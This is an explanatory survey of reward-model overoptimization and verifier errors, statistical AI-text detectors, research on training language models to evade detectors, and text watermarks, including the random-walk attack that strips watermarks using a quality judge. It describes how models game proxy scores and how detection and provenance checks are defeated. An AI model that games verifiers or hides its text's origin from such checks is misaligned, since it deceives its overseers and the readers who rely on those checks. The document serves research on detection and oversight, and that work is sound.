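The simplest way to apply optimization pressure to a proxy is best-of-n selection, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. A high score here means a good answer, the reverse of a monitor's flag. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares the risk of selecting this way to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

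Researchers usually measure this pressure by the KL divergence from the original model:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. To derive the formula, give each output its percentile rank u among everything the model might produce. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density under the new distribution, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n. The result is 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so 250 times as many samples raise the divergence only about ninefold.

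The formula assumes that the model almost never gives the same answer twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

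A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how selection can first help and then hurt. Three outputs have true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 but proxy scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output scores slightly higher than the best. Suppose the model produces them 50%, 49% and 1% of the time.

| n | Chance that the worst output wins | Average true quality |
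|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.58 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.40 |

The proxy scores the bad output highest, but only one answer in a hundred is bad. With five samples, a bad output rarely appears, so the proxy mostly helps to choose the best output over the mediocre one. With 500, a bad output almost always appears and is chosen. A test of the proxy on single answers would look reassuring because so few of them are bad.

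### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 family. They studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers that the gold model had labeled. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

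The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

- for best-of-n, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gain and β the later damage. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Beyond that, the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They attributed α mainly to regressional Goodhart and β to extremal Goodhart.

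Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence. It acted like stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Their gold model was a stand-in for people, and people can be fooled. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. This experiment couldn't capture that kind of concealment because it defined the gold score as the truth.

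### When the curve turns

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and finds that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fits them too. But true quality does not have to fall with every proxy. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

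For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain which of these to expect. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the average scores matter most. With many, the spread matters more, because the more variable group produces more extreme scores. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, and right answers have the higher average but wrong answers the wider spread, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

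n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the averages differ by 2 instead, n* is about 3,000, so a modestly better checker can withstand far more selection. If right answers have the wider spread, more samples eventually bring the success rate close to 100%.

More preference data also delays the turn, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, whichever is smaller. Doubling the gain can therefore require going from a thousand comparisons to about a trillion. Another approach is to penalize answers unlike those the reward model normally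 sees. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that subtracting such a penalty kept best-of-n performance improving where the standard version rose and then fell.

A developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell when further optimization starts to reduce true quality. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, divide answers into correct ones, wrong ones that the verifier accepts, and rejected ones. Suppose a model's acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80% during training, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The reward rises by 20 points, but correct answers fall from 54% to 48% of the total. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct, so no analysis of that record alone can reveal the problem.

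Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers for correctness and use the results to adjust training. In their language-model experiment, verifier reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the audits reversed the decline. But each audit requires someone who can tell whether the answer is right, which nobody can yet do for a forecast about 2050.

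## Recognizing AI text by its statistics

An AI-text detector usually has only the text to work with. Unless the developer has added a signal such as a watermark, detection depends on how models happen to write differently from people. Those differences can shrink as models change, and training a model against a detector deliberately shrinks them.

### Trained classifiers

Most detectors on the market are classifiers trained, like the Grover classifier, on texts labeled as human or AI. The clues a classifier learns to use can be trivial. AI answers tend to be longer than human ones, for example, so a classifier could score well just by measuring length. To prevent this, *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) matched each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its length.

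Their classifiers still did almost perfectly on new texts from the same collection, with AUROCs of at least 0.994. A simpler program that used about 60 countable features did just as well. Its most useful features were the density of stock AI phrases and how much the predictability of the text varied from sentence to sentence. Asking a general-purpose chatbot to judge whether a text was AI-written worked less well, with an AUROC of 0.909 for GPT-4o-mini.

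Detectors are less reliable on texts unlike their training data. Baidya and colleagues used two collections of answers, one by ChatGPT and the other by Mistral-7B, a small open model. Every fine-tuned network did worse on the collection it hadn't trained on.

### Measuring how probable a text is

Some detectors need no labeled examples. They measure how predictable a text is to a language model, usually by its perplexity, which is low for predictable text. AI text usually has lower perplexity than human text because models tend to generate likely words.

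Perplexity is misleading when a text's subject is unusual. *DACTYL* (2025) repeats a well-known example in which GPT-4 writes a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Capybaras and astrophysics rarely appear together, so the passage has high perplexity and looks human-written to a detector without access to the prompt.

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) corrects for this by using two language models. The Binoculars test divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. A strange subject raises both numbers. Suppose the capybara passage and a human blog post both have a log-perplexity of 3, but the cross-perplexity is 4 for the passage and 3 for the post. The passage's ratio is 0.75 and the post's is 1, and a lower ratio points to AI.

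*DetectGPT* (2023) presents a test that compares a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. A separate model replaces some of the words, and the detector then computes

d = log p(x) − average of log p(x′),

where p(x) is the probability that a language model gives the original passage and p(x′) is the probability it gives an altered copy. A model that writes by choosing probable words tends to end up near a local peak of probability, so most small changes make its passage less probable. Human wording usually isn't on such a peak. If a machine-written passage has a log-probability of −300 and its copies average −320, d is 20. If a human passage has −360 and its copies average −361, d is only 1, even though the human passage is the less probable of the two.

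DetectGPT works best when it can use the same model that wrote the text, but a teacher or editor seldom knows which model that was. It is also slow because it has to score many copies. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) is faster because it examines the probability of each word in its context instead of rescoring whole passages. Researchers still use Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT as baselines, for instance in *SPADE* (November 2026).

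### A limit on every detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between AI text and human text. For any set of texts, a random AI text and a random human text each have some chance of belonging to it. TV is the largest difference between those two chances across all possible sets. It is 0 if models and people write every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

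The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The share of AI texts it catches therefore can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human texts catches at most 21% of AI texts. A detector with that false positive rate can catch 90% of AI texts only if TV is at least 0.89.

The limit on AUROC follows from this. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of AI texts caught against the false positive rate, as the threshold varies. On the best conceivable curve, the share caught starts at TV, rises in step with the false positive rate until it reaches 100%, and stays there. The area under that curve is the limit:

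AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With TV at 0.2, this comes to 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68.

The best detector may not reach the limit. Suppose AI and human texts differ only in one phrase, which appears in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human texts. TV is again 0.2, but a detector can only check for the phrase, so the best AUROC is 0.60.

The theorem holds for any two sources of text. Sadasivan and colleagues concluded from it that detection will get harder as models improve, but this conclusion also assumes that better models write more like people. Their evidence for that assumption was limited because nobody can measure TV directly for real text. In one experiment, small networks learned an artificial language with sentences three tokens long. In another, the researchers compared four sizes of GPT-2 with web text after collapsing the vocabulary into five categories. Larger models came closer to the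 original text in both experiments. But developers train today's chatbots both to imitate web text and to be helpful assistants, and the second kind of training could just as well make their style more recognizable.

### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, from the same computer science department at the University of Maryland, replied within weeks in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). They pointed out that the limit applies to a single sample, while a detector can often examine several. They gave the example of a suspected Twitter bot, from whose account anyone can collect hundreds of posts.

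In the example with the telltale phrase, checking one text gives the right answer 60% of the time. With 25 independent texts from one source, going by whether most of them contain the phrase is right about 85% of the time. With 101 texts, it is right about 98% of the time. In general, Chakraborty and colleagues found that the number of texts needed grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − target AUROC)).

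Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of texts needed. A longer text also helps because it contains more evidence, although its sentences aren't independent of each other.

The two results are compatible because Sadasivan and colleagues held the amount of text fixed and asked what happens as TV shrinks, while Chakraborty and colleagues held TV fixed above zero and added text. The second result also assumes that all the texts come from the same source. A student who used a chatbot for one essay out of five breaks that assumption, and pooling the essays would dilute the evidence. If training a model lowers TV from 0.2 to 0.02, a detector needs about 100 times as many texts. A moderator reviewing a busy account may have that many, but a teacher won't.

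### Training a model against a detector

Sadasivan and colleagues had predicted that people could deliberately reduce the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) measured how far a detector's accuracy falls when a model is trained on its score. They trained the open model Llama-2 7B to produce text that a detector rated as more human, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model.

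OpenAI's RoBERTa-large detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on the original model's text and 0.63 on the trained model's text. The training barely reduced fluency. The model's perplexity on human web text, a rough test of whether it can still model ordinary language, rose from 8.7 to 9.0. GPT-4 rated the trained model's writing as slightly more fluent than the original's, while human raters slightly favored the original's.

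The effect carried over to some other detectors. The AUROC of Originality, a commercial detector built on a similar network, fell from 0.99 to 0.69. DetectGPT's AUROC stayed at 0.81, and the AUROC of GPTZero, another commercial detector, rose from a poor 0.57 to 0.63. Removing the clues that one detector relied on evidently left other clues in place.

The reward depended only on how human the text looked, so only the KL penalty kept the text meaningful. When the penalty was too weak, the output became nonsense. One model trained against GPTZero lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.06, meaning that GPTZero nearly always rated the model's text as more human than a person's. The model's sample began as the abstract of a neuroimaging paper and then switched to British Army battalions in Singapore.

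Nicks and colleagues advised people to stop relying on detectors, because anyone could use a new detector as the next training target. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a September 2026 competition. Their system succeeded almost completely against the detector used in training but only partly against unseen ones, and its text was simpler.

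### The style that survived

Training against a detector might remove all the marks of machine writing, or only the ones the detector measures. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, tested this with a network designed to recognize authors. It converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts by the same author get similar lists whatever their topic. Their detector compares a new text with 100 known samples from the suspected model.

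They repeated the kind of training that Nicks and colleagues had used, on three open models writing Reddit comments. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Detector | Before training | After training against Fast-DetectGPT | After training against the style detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Binoculars | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Detector comparing meaning | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
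| Detector comparing style | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The detector that compares meaning had the same 100 samples, so the samples alone don't explain the style detector's success. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that human writing has no single style for a model to move toward, so a model trained only to look less like a machine doesn't end up writing like any particular person.

They then tried to defeat their own detector by building a rewriting model that imitates individual human authors. On single texts, it evaded all nine detectors they tested. Detection recovered when they pooled several texts, as Chakraborty and colleagues' result predicts. On Reddit, five texts were enough to detect a model trained against Fast-DetectGPT, but the rewriting model remained hard to detect with up to 50. On blogs, which differ from the Reddit comments it was trained on, five texts were enough to detect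 the rewriting model too.

The style detector requires samples of machine-written text, which also gives it an advantage over Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. It remained effective when those samples came from other models.

The first version of the paper, released in May 2025 as *Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors Still Have a Distinct Style*, supported earlier recommendations not to rely on detection. The later version, in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, recommends judging a source by several texts instead of one. A university may have a student's earlier essays, and a conference may have several reviews by the same person. Using several texts would also reduce false accusations, though it can't help with somebody's first submission.

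### Commercial detectors and conflicting benchmarks

By 2025, the best commercial detectors were much better than those Nicks and colleagues tested. Jabarian and Imas compared three of them, along with an open RoBERTa detector, on 1,992 passages ranging from news stories to résumés. The AI passages came from four leading models of the time. On medium and long passages, Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives. It was the only detector that could keep false positives under 0.5% without missing much AI text, and it still worked on passages that a humanizer had rewritten. GPTZero and Originality had trouble with humanized text and with passages under 50 words. Jabarian and Imas judged the open detector unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

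Baidya and colleagues were more pessimistic in March 2026, finding that no detector worked reliably when both the model and the subject were new. But they didn't test the leading commercial products. They trained their own classifiers on one model's answers at a time, whereas a company can keep adding text from new models to its training data. Their result therefore applies more to detectors with narrow training data than to detection in general.

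*IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, October 2026) makes a broader comparison, using averages from 19 sets of AI text and 19 sets of human text.

| Detector | Method | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 | Commercial classifier | 97.3% | 0.3% |
| EditLens-3B | Open classifier | 81.8% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Probability test | 75.3% | 23.0% |
| Binoculars | Probability test | 40.3% | 1.0% |
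| Likelihood | Average word probability | 4.4% | 2.6% |

The simplest probability test, in the last row, hardly distinguished the two kinds of text. Baidya and colleagues had obtained an AUROC of about 0.91 from perplexity on text by ChatGPT and Mistral-7B. One plausible reason for the gap is that newer models write less predictable text, though the tests also differ in other ways.

Under Sadasivan and colleagues' limit, a detector can't catch 97.3% of AI texts and flag only 0.3% of human ones, as Pangram did, unless TV is at least 0.97. The two kinds of text in these benchmarks were therefore still very far apart, though part of that distance may come from how the researchers chose the texts. Even so, the limit had not yet become a practical obstacle to detecting ordinary, undisguised AI text.

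An average this high can hide large gaps. In a separate test of AI-written documents in 24 languages, Pangram 4 detected all of the German documents and none of the Amharic ones.

### Looking for AI ideas instead of AI phrasing

In August 2026, Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," he responded. The *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the article by arguing that what matters is whether it "reflects an author's original argument". Rajendhran and colleagues, who recount the episode, built a detector called IdeaLens to identify the origin of a document's ideas, regardless of who or what wrote the sentences.

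IdeaLens classifies a document from an outline instead of its sentences. A language model writes the outline, giving each item a role, such as "claim" or "recommendation", and a short description. For training, another model paraphrased about 842,000 such outlines of web documents to remove wording left over from the originals. IdeaLens then learned to predict from each outline whether Pangram had classified the full document as human or AI. As a control, the researchers trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text, using the same network, documents and labels.

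The two detectors agree on most documents written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, but disagree when the ideas and the words come from different sources. When a model wrote documents from detailed outlines of human work, IdeaLens flagged 7% of them, while ProseLens flagged 87% and Pangram 4 flagged 92%. The researchers also asked 17 computer science students and faculty to write 50 stories from outlines of AI-written ones. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these stories, ProseLens flagged none, and Pangram 4 flagged 8%.

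Rajendhran and colleagues then compared the detectors on AI text humanized or otherwise altered to avoid detection. The results are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Detector | Caught before alteration | Caught after alteration | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaLens | 89.6% | 83.2% | 6.4 |
| EditLens-3B | 95.7% | 53.1% | 42.6 |
| ProseLens | 99.9% | 89.3% | 10.6 |
| Pangram 4 | 99.7% | 94.7% | 4.9 |

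IdeaLens lost far less than EditLens-3B, but this doesn't show that ideas are harder to disguise than prose, because Pangram 4 analyzes prose and lost less than either. The fairest comparison is with ProseLens, which differs from IdeaLens only in its input. ProseLens lost 4 points more than IdeaLens but still caught more of the altered texts.

Even that 4-point gap depends partly on one benchmark, where IdeaLens caught 68% of ordinary AI peer reviews and 86% of a small humanized sample, which lowered its average loss. Without that benchmark, IdeaLens lost about 10 points on average and ProseLens about 12. ProseLens's losses also came partly from tampering with individual characters, which the outlining step cleans up. A prose detector could clean up its input too, without analyzing ideas.

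### Are deeper traits costlier to remove?

Rewording an essay makes it little less useful to the user, but changing its argument or examples may make it much less useful, because those are often what the user wanted from the model. If AI ideas are recognizable, hiding them should therefore damage the output more than hiding AI phrasing does.

*Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) ran an existing detector both on texts and on versions that a language model had stripped down to their main content. Humanizing made the full texts look more human but changed the scores of the stripped-down versions much less. Combining these scores with a third one for style improved AUROC on humanized text by 22.3%.

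Rajendhran and colleagues found more direct evidence that evading detection can involve losing content. After one kind of paraphrasing, the documents that IdeaLens still caught had kept 84% of the items in their original outlines on average, while those it now missed had kept only 34%. The paraphrased documents escaped detection mostly because their content had changed. With a commercial humanizer, however, the figures were 44% and 37%, so the loss of content explained little about which documents escaped.

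These results don't show how IdeaLens would perform if somebody trained a model specifically against it, because the altered texts came from existing benchmarks whose creators had other detectors in mind. The style detector's history is a reason for caution. It withstood ordinary training against its score, but failed on single texts once Rivera Soto and colleagues designed a system around imitating human style. Their system took 5.6 seconds per text, about ten times as long as the model trained against Fast-DetectGPT. The extra time would matter to somebody producing millions of posts, but hardly to a student with an essay due.

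Because IdeaLens tries to detect the source of a document's ideas rather than its prose, it also suits different uses. A school can't use it to enforce a ban on AI-written prose, because a student who gives a chatbot their own detailed plan will usually pass. A magazine that cares only about original arguments might prefer a detector that passes such work. IdeaLens is also limited by the quality of its training labels, which came from a prose detector and rest on the assumption that a document's words and ideas had the same source.

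Some of the traits that IdeaLens associates with AI are also faults in the writing. It rates ideas as more AI-like when they include numbers without the context needed to check them, or claims that go beyond the evidence given. It rates them as more human when they include drawbacks or name sources that a reader could look up. Fixing those faults would lower the score and improve the article, whereas ordinary rewording doesn't improve it. But IdeaLens doesn't look up the sources, so a low score isn't evidence that they exist or support the claims.

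## Watermarks and signed records of origin

A company that runs a model can add a signal to the model's text instead of relying on how that text happens to differ from human writing. A text watermark puts this signal in the choice of words, where someone with a secret key can detect it. A signed record is a note attached to a file, signed by a company or a device, that gives the file's origin.

### The green-list watermark

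Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program then draws one at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, add a signal by interfering slightly with that draw:

1. The program feeds a key and the preceding token or tokens into a random number generator.
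2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, here of equal size.
3. The program makes every green token somewhat more likely and draws the next token.
4. It makes a new split for the token after that.

The boost has much effect only where more than one token is likely. Suppose it doubles the weight of every green token. If "big" and "large" each have a 50% chance of coming next, and only "large" is green, the chance of "large" rises to 67%. But if "Paris" has a 99.9% chance, it keeps a chance of at least 99.8% even when it is red.

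To test a text, the key holder recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens, which doesn't require access to the model. Somebody writing without the key will use a green token about half the time. The z-score measures how far the count g exceeds that expectation, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T),

where T is the number of tokens and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. For 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens has a z-score of 30/7.1, or 4.2. An unmarked text would score that high only about once in 70,000 times.

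If a rewrite gives half of the tokens new colors at random, the other 100 tokens still include 65 green ones and the recolored 100 include about 50, for a total of about 115. The z-score falls to 15/7.1, or 2.1, a score that about one in 50 unmarked texts would reach. A detector with a 1% false positive rate needs at least 117 green tokens, so it would miss this text. Each split depends on the preceding text, so replacing one word can also recolor the next.

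Longer texts give stronger evidence. If 65% of the tokens are green, z is 2.1 for 50 tokens, 4.2 for 200 and 6 for 400. The half-rewritten text of 200 tokens therefore gives about as much evidence as an unedited text of 50 tokens.

The false positive rate is where a watermark most clearly improves on an ordinary detector. Pangram's rate of 0.3% is an average over particular collections of human writing, and it could be higher for writers unlike those in the collections. A watermark's rate follows from the random choice of key, so it holds for any text that somebody wrote without regard to the key, whatever their style or native language. (The formula does assume that the colors are independent. A text that repeats a phrase also repeats its colors, so the detector should count the phrase once.)

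The watermark's signal has very little to do with whether the text is correct, because it comes from choices where either word would do, and a factual figure has only one right answer. Suppose a watermarked model had written the AP's report that Netflix shares had decreased 71%. Correcting the figure would change a few tokens and barely lower the z-score, while rewording the sentences around it would lower the z-score without fixing the error. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that the company's own watermark is sparser in factual passages and in code because they leave fewer free choices.

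### SynthID-Text and undetectable watermarks

The green list raises the probability of some words above what the model assigned. Later designs avoid this, at least on average. Google DeepMind published one of them, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them, using scores computed from the key and the preceding tokens.

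In the simplest version of the tournament, two candidate tokens each have a score of 0 or 1, and the higher score wins. A random token has a score of 1 half the time, but the winner of two different candidates has a score of 1 three-quarters of the time. The key holder can detect this excess of 1s in a long enough text. If both candidates are the same token, such as "Paris", the tournament has no effect.

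The tournament favors some words over others with any one key, but each word's probability, averaged over all possible keys, equals its original probability. Anthropic says that Google tested the effect on quality by watermarking answers to some of the traffic to its Gemini models. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings didn't differ significantly between watermarked and unmarked answers.

Cryptographers have designed watermarks that are undetectable without the key, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish marked output from ordinary output. Such a watermark can't lower quality in any way a reader could notice, because the reader could then use that difference to tell marked text from ordinary text. But it may still be removable, since people can alter a text without knowing whether it contains a mark.

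A watermark can make a model's answers less varied, which is only visible when several answers are compared. If the key and the preceding words fully determine each word choice, a model that receives the same question repeatedly may keep giving the same answer. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, from December 2, 2026, addresses this with several hidden sets of keys. The company reports detecting 91–95% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with answers almost as varied as unmarked ones. OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, instead limits how much of the model's randomness the mark may use up.

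### Which models mark their text

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced text watermarks in 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for all its current models, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, and for older ones back to Opus 3, except in certain settings on some older models. The watermarks use a version of SynthID-Text and apply worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

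In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 5, 2026), OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU within weeks. Business customers elsewhere can turn the mark on, but it isn't a global default. Google has released SynthID-Text as open-source software, and the think tank CEPA reports that Google uses SynthID in Gemini.

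In OpenAI's tests of textGrain, detection depended on the length of the text and whether it had been edited. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo. The rates for mathematics were substantially lower. The EU's code of practice asks for marks on text longer than 200 tokens, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. Near that length, textGrain misses about one in five unedited psychology passages.

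Fan Xiaoli's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026) reports a separate test on 400-token texts, in which detection fell from 92% to 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% after they replaced 25%. Fan's interviewee, the first author on OpenAI's technical paper, regards the watermark as a lead for investigators, not a verdict. The Next Web (2026) argued that a watermark like Anthropic's "catches the honest and misses the deliberate". Anthropic had published no error rates for its watermark when the outlet examined it in August.

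Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, but says it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person rethought every sentence, but not if another model did the rewriting.

### The theorem against strong watermarks

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can withstand every attacker if two assumptions hold. A better watermark might still withstand more editing than textGrain does.

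Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark has to resist only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. The theorem concerns strong watermarks. They consider weak watermarks useful for purposes such as keeping AI text out of training data or making cheating less convenient.

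The attacker starts with a prompt x and a marked answer y. Let Q(x, y) be the quality of y as an answer to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker succeeds by producing another answer y′ that the detector doesn't flag and for which

Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y).

Under this definition, y′ doesn't have to mean the same as y. A student who wants to disguise an AI-written essay can use any essay that would earn the same grade, not just a paraphrase of the original.

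The two assumptions are about what the attacker can do. In theoretical computer science, an "oracle" is a procedure that someone can consult without knowing how it works.

- With a quality oracle, the attacker can tell whether an altered answer is at least as good as the original.
- With a perturbation oracle, the attacker can make random changes that preserve quality at least some of the time. A long series of such changes must also be able to lead from any good answer to any other, passing only through good answers on the way.

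In the proof, each good answer to a prompt is a point on a map, and a path connects two points if a single change turns one answer into the other. The attacker starts at the marked answer and moves at random, using the quality oracle to reject any step to a worse answer. After enough steps, the attacker's position no longer depends on the starting point. Neither the map nor the steps depend on the secret key, so the final answer is almost independent of the key.

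An attacker can defeat a watermark detector by producing an answer that is independent of the watermark key. If the detector's false positive rate is 1%, it flags only 1% of such answers, so the attacker's answer goes undetected about 99% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the type of watermark, or to have access to the detector. A low false positive rate protects honest writers, but it also guarantees that most good answers are unmarked.

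The simplest version of the theorem guarantees a success rate of only about (1 − false positive rate)/2, or 45% if the false positive rate is 10%. The rate is halved because this version assumes good paths only among answers of at least median quality. If there are also good paths among lower-quality answers, the success rate approaches 1 minus the false positive rate.

Some prompts have only one good answer, such as a set of equations with a unique solution and a required format. An attacker can't replace that answer with another good one, but a watermark couldn't have been embedded in it either, because the model had no free choices. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the second assumption to hold wherever watermarking is possible. The theorem doesn't establish how many steps a real text would need, so it could hold even if the attack took millions of years.

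They also tried a version of the attack on three text watermarks, using 200-token continuations of news articles by the open model Llama 2 7B. For the green-list watermark, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4 compared the original and altered texts on a scale from −1 (strongly prefers the original) to 1 (strongly prefers the altered text), and its average score was −0.09.

### The attacker's quality judge is a defect monitor

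The attacker uses the quality oracle to filter out changes that would spoil a good answer, just as developers use a defect monitor to filter out bad answers. Any advance in automated quality checking can therefore help people remove watermarks.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the filter mattered. The model that proposed changes in their attack was much weaker than the one that had written the watermarked text. When the weaker model wrote 40 continuations by itself, GPT-4 judged every one much worse than the watermarked version. The weaker model could preserve the quality of the stronger model's text only because the filter rejected its bad changes.

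"Watermarks in the Sand" predicts that it will become more realistic over time to assume the attacker has a quality oracle, meaning a way to judge whether an output is good. The paper argues that a model that can write a good essay should be able to recognize one, so the attacker could even use the watermarked model itself as the judge. If this is right, a company that improves its model also weakens its own watermark.

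The theorem offers no similar help to someone trying to get a wrong answer past a defect monitor. Progress in detecting errors undermines watermark detection, but a better watermark detector wouldn't make false claims look more accurate to a fact-checker. This asymmetry supports the case for monitoring errors.

The attacker's judge, though, has to assess everything that makes the output useful, which is harder than finding factual errors alone. A student's essay can have all its facts right and still lose marks for an incoherent argument.

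The attacker is also optimizing against an imperfect monitor, so a long series of changes gives the judge many chances to miss damage. If each accepted change has a 2% chance of doing harm that the judge overlooks, the text has only a 13% chance of being unharmed after 100 changes. A watermark on valuable text is therefore safest when the available judges are poor.

### How the attack performed in later tests

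In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on longer texts and with human judges. They had Llama 3.1 70B write 270 news articles, stories and essays with three watermarks, including a green list, and tried seven ways of altering the texts.

To test whether the altered texts became independent of their starting points, they took two answers to the same prompt and altered one of them over as many as 1,000 steps. They then asked language models which answer the result came from. Together, the models identified the correct answer in all 4,555 tests, whereas they would have had to guess if the starting point no longer mattered. Llama alone got 98.8% right, and two other models resolved the rest.

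Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested the quality oracle by asking people to compare 795 altered texts with the originals. The best automated judge, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned for the task, agreed only moderately with the human verdicts, with an F1 score of 77%. Llama 3.1 70B, which had written the watermarked texts, scored 67% without extra training. They doubt that checking is easier than writing for language models, because training rewards the models mainly for producing plausible text.

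The full attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases on average. People who reviewed a sample of those successes judged only 40% of the texts to be at least as good as the originals, which reduced the success rate to about 10%. One combination of watermark and attack reached 49% after human review, while several never succeeded.

The tracing result offers limited reassurance, because a quarter of the attacks removed the watermark even though every altered text remained traceable. A story can keep its plot and characters after changes to its wording have removed the signal. The theorem relies on complete independence from the starting point to guarantee that an attack succeeds, but an attack can succeed without it.

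The 10% figure may also be somewhat too low. Reviewers chose the better text or declared a tie, and an altered text counted as damaged whenever they preferred the original. If the two texts were equally good and a reviewer picked one instead of declaring a tie, the altered text would count as damaged half the time. The review was also small, with ten volunteers and at most 20 texts for each combination.

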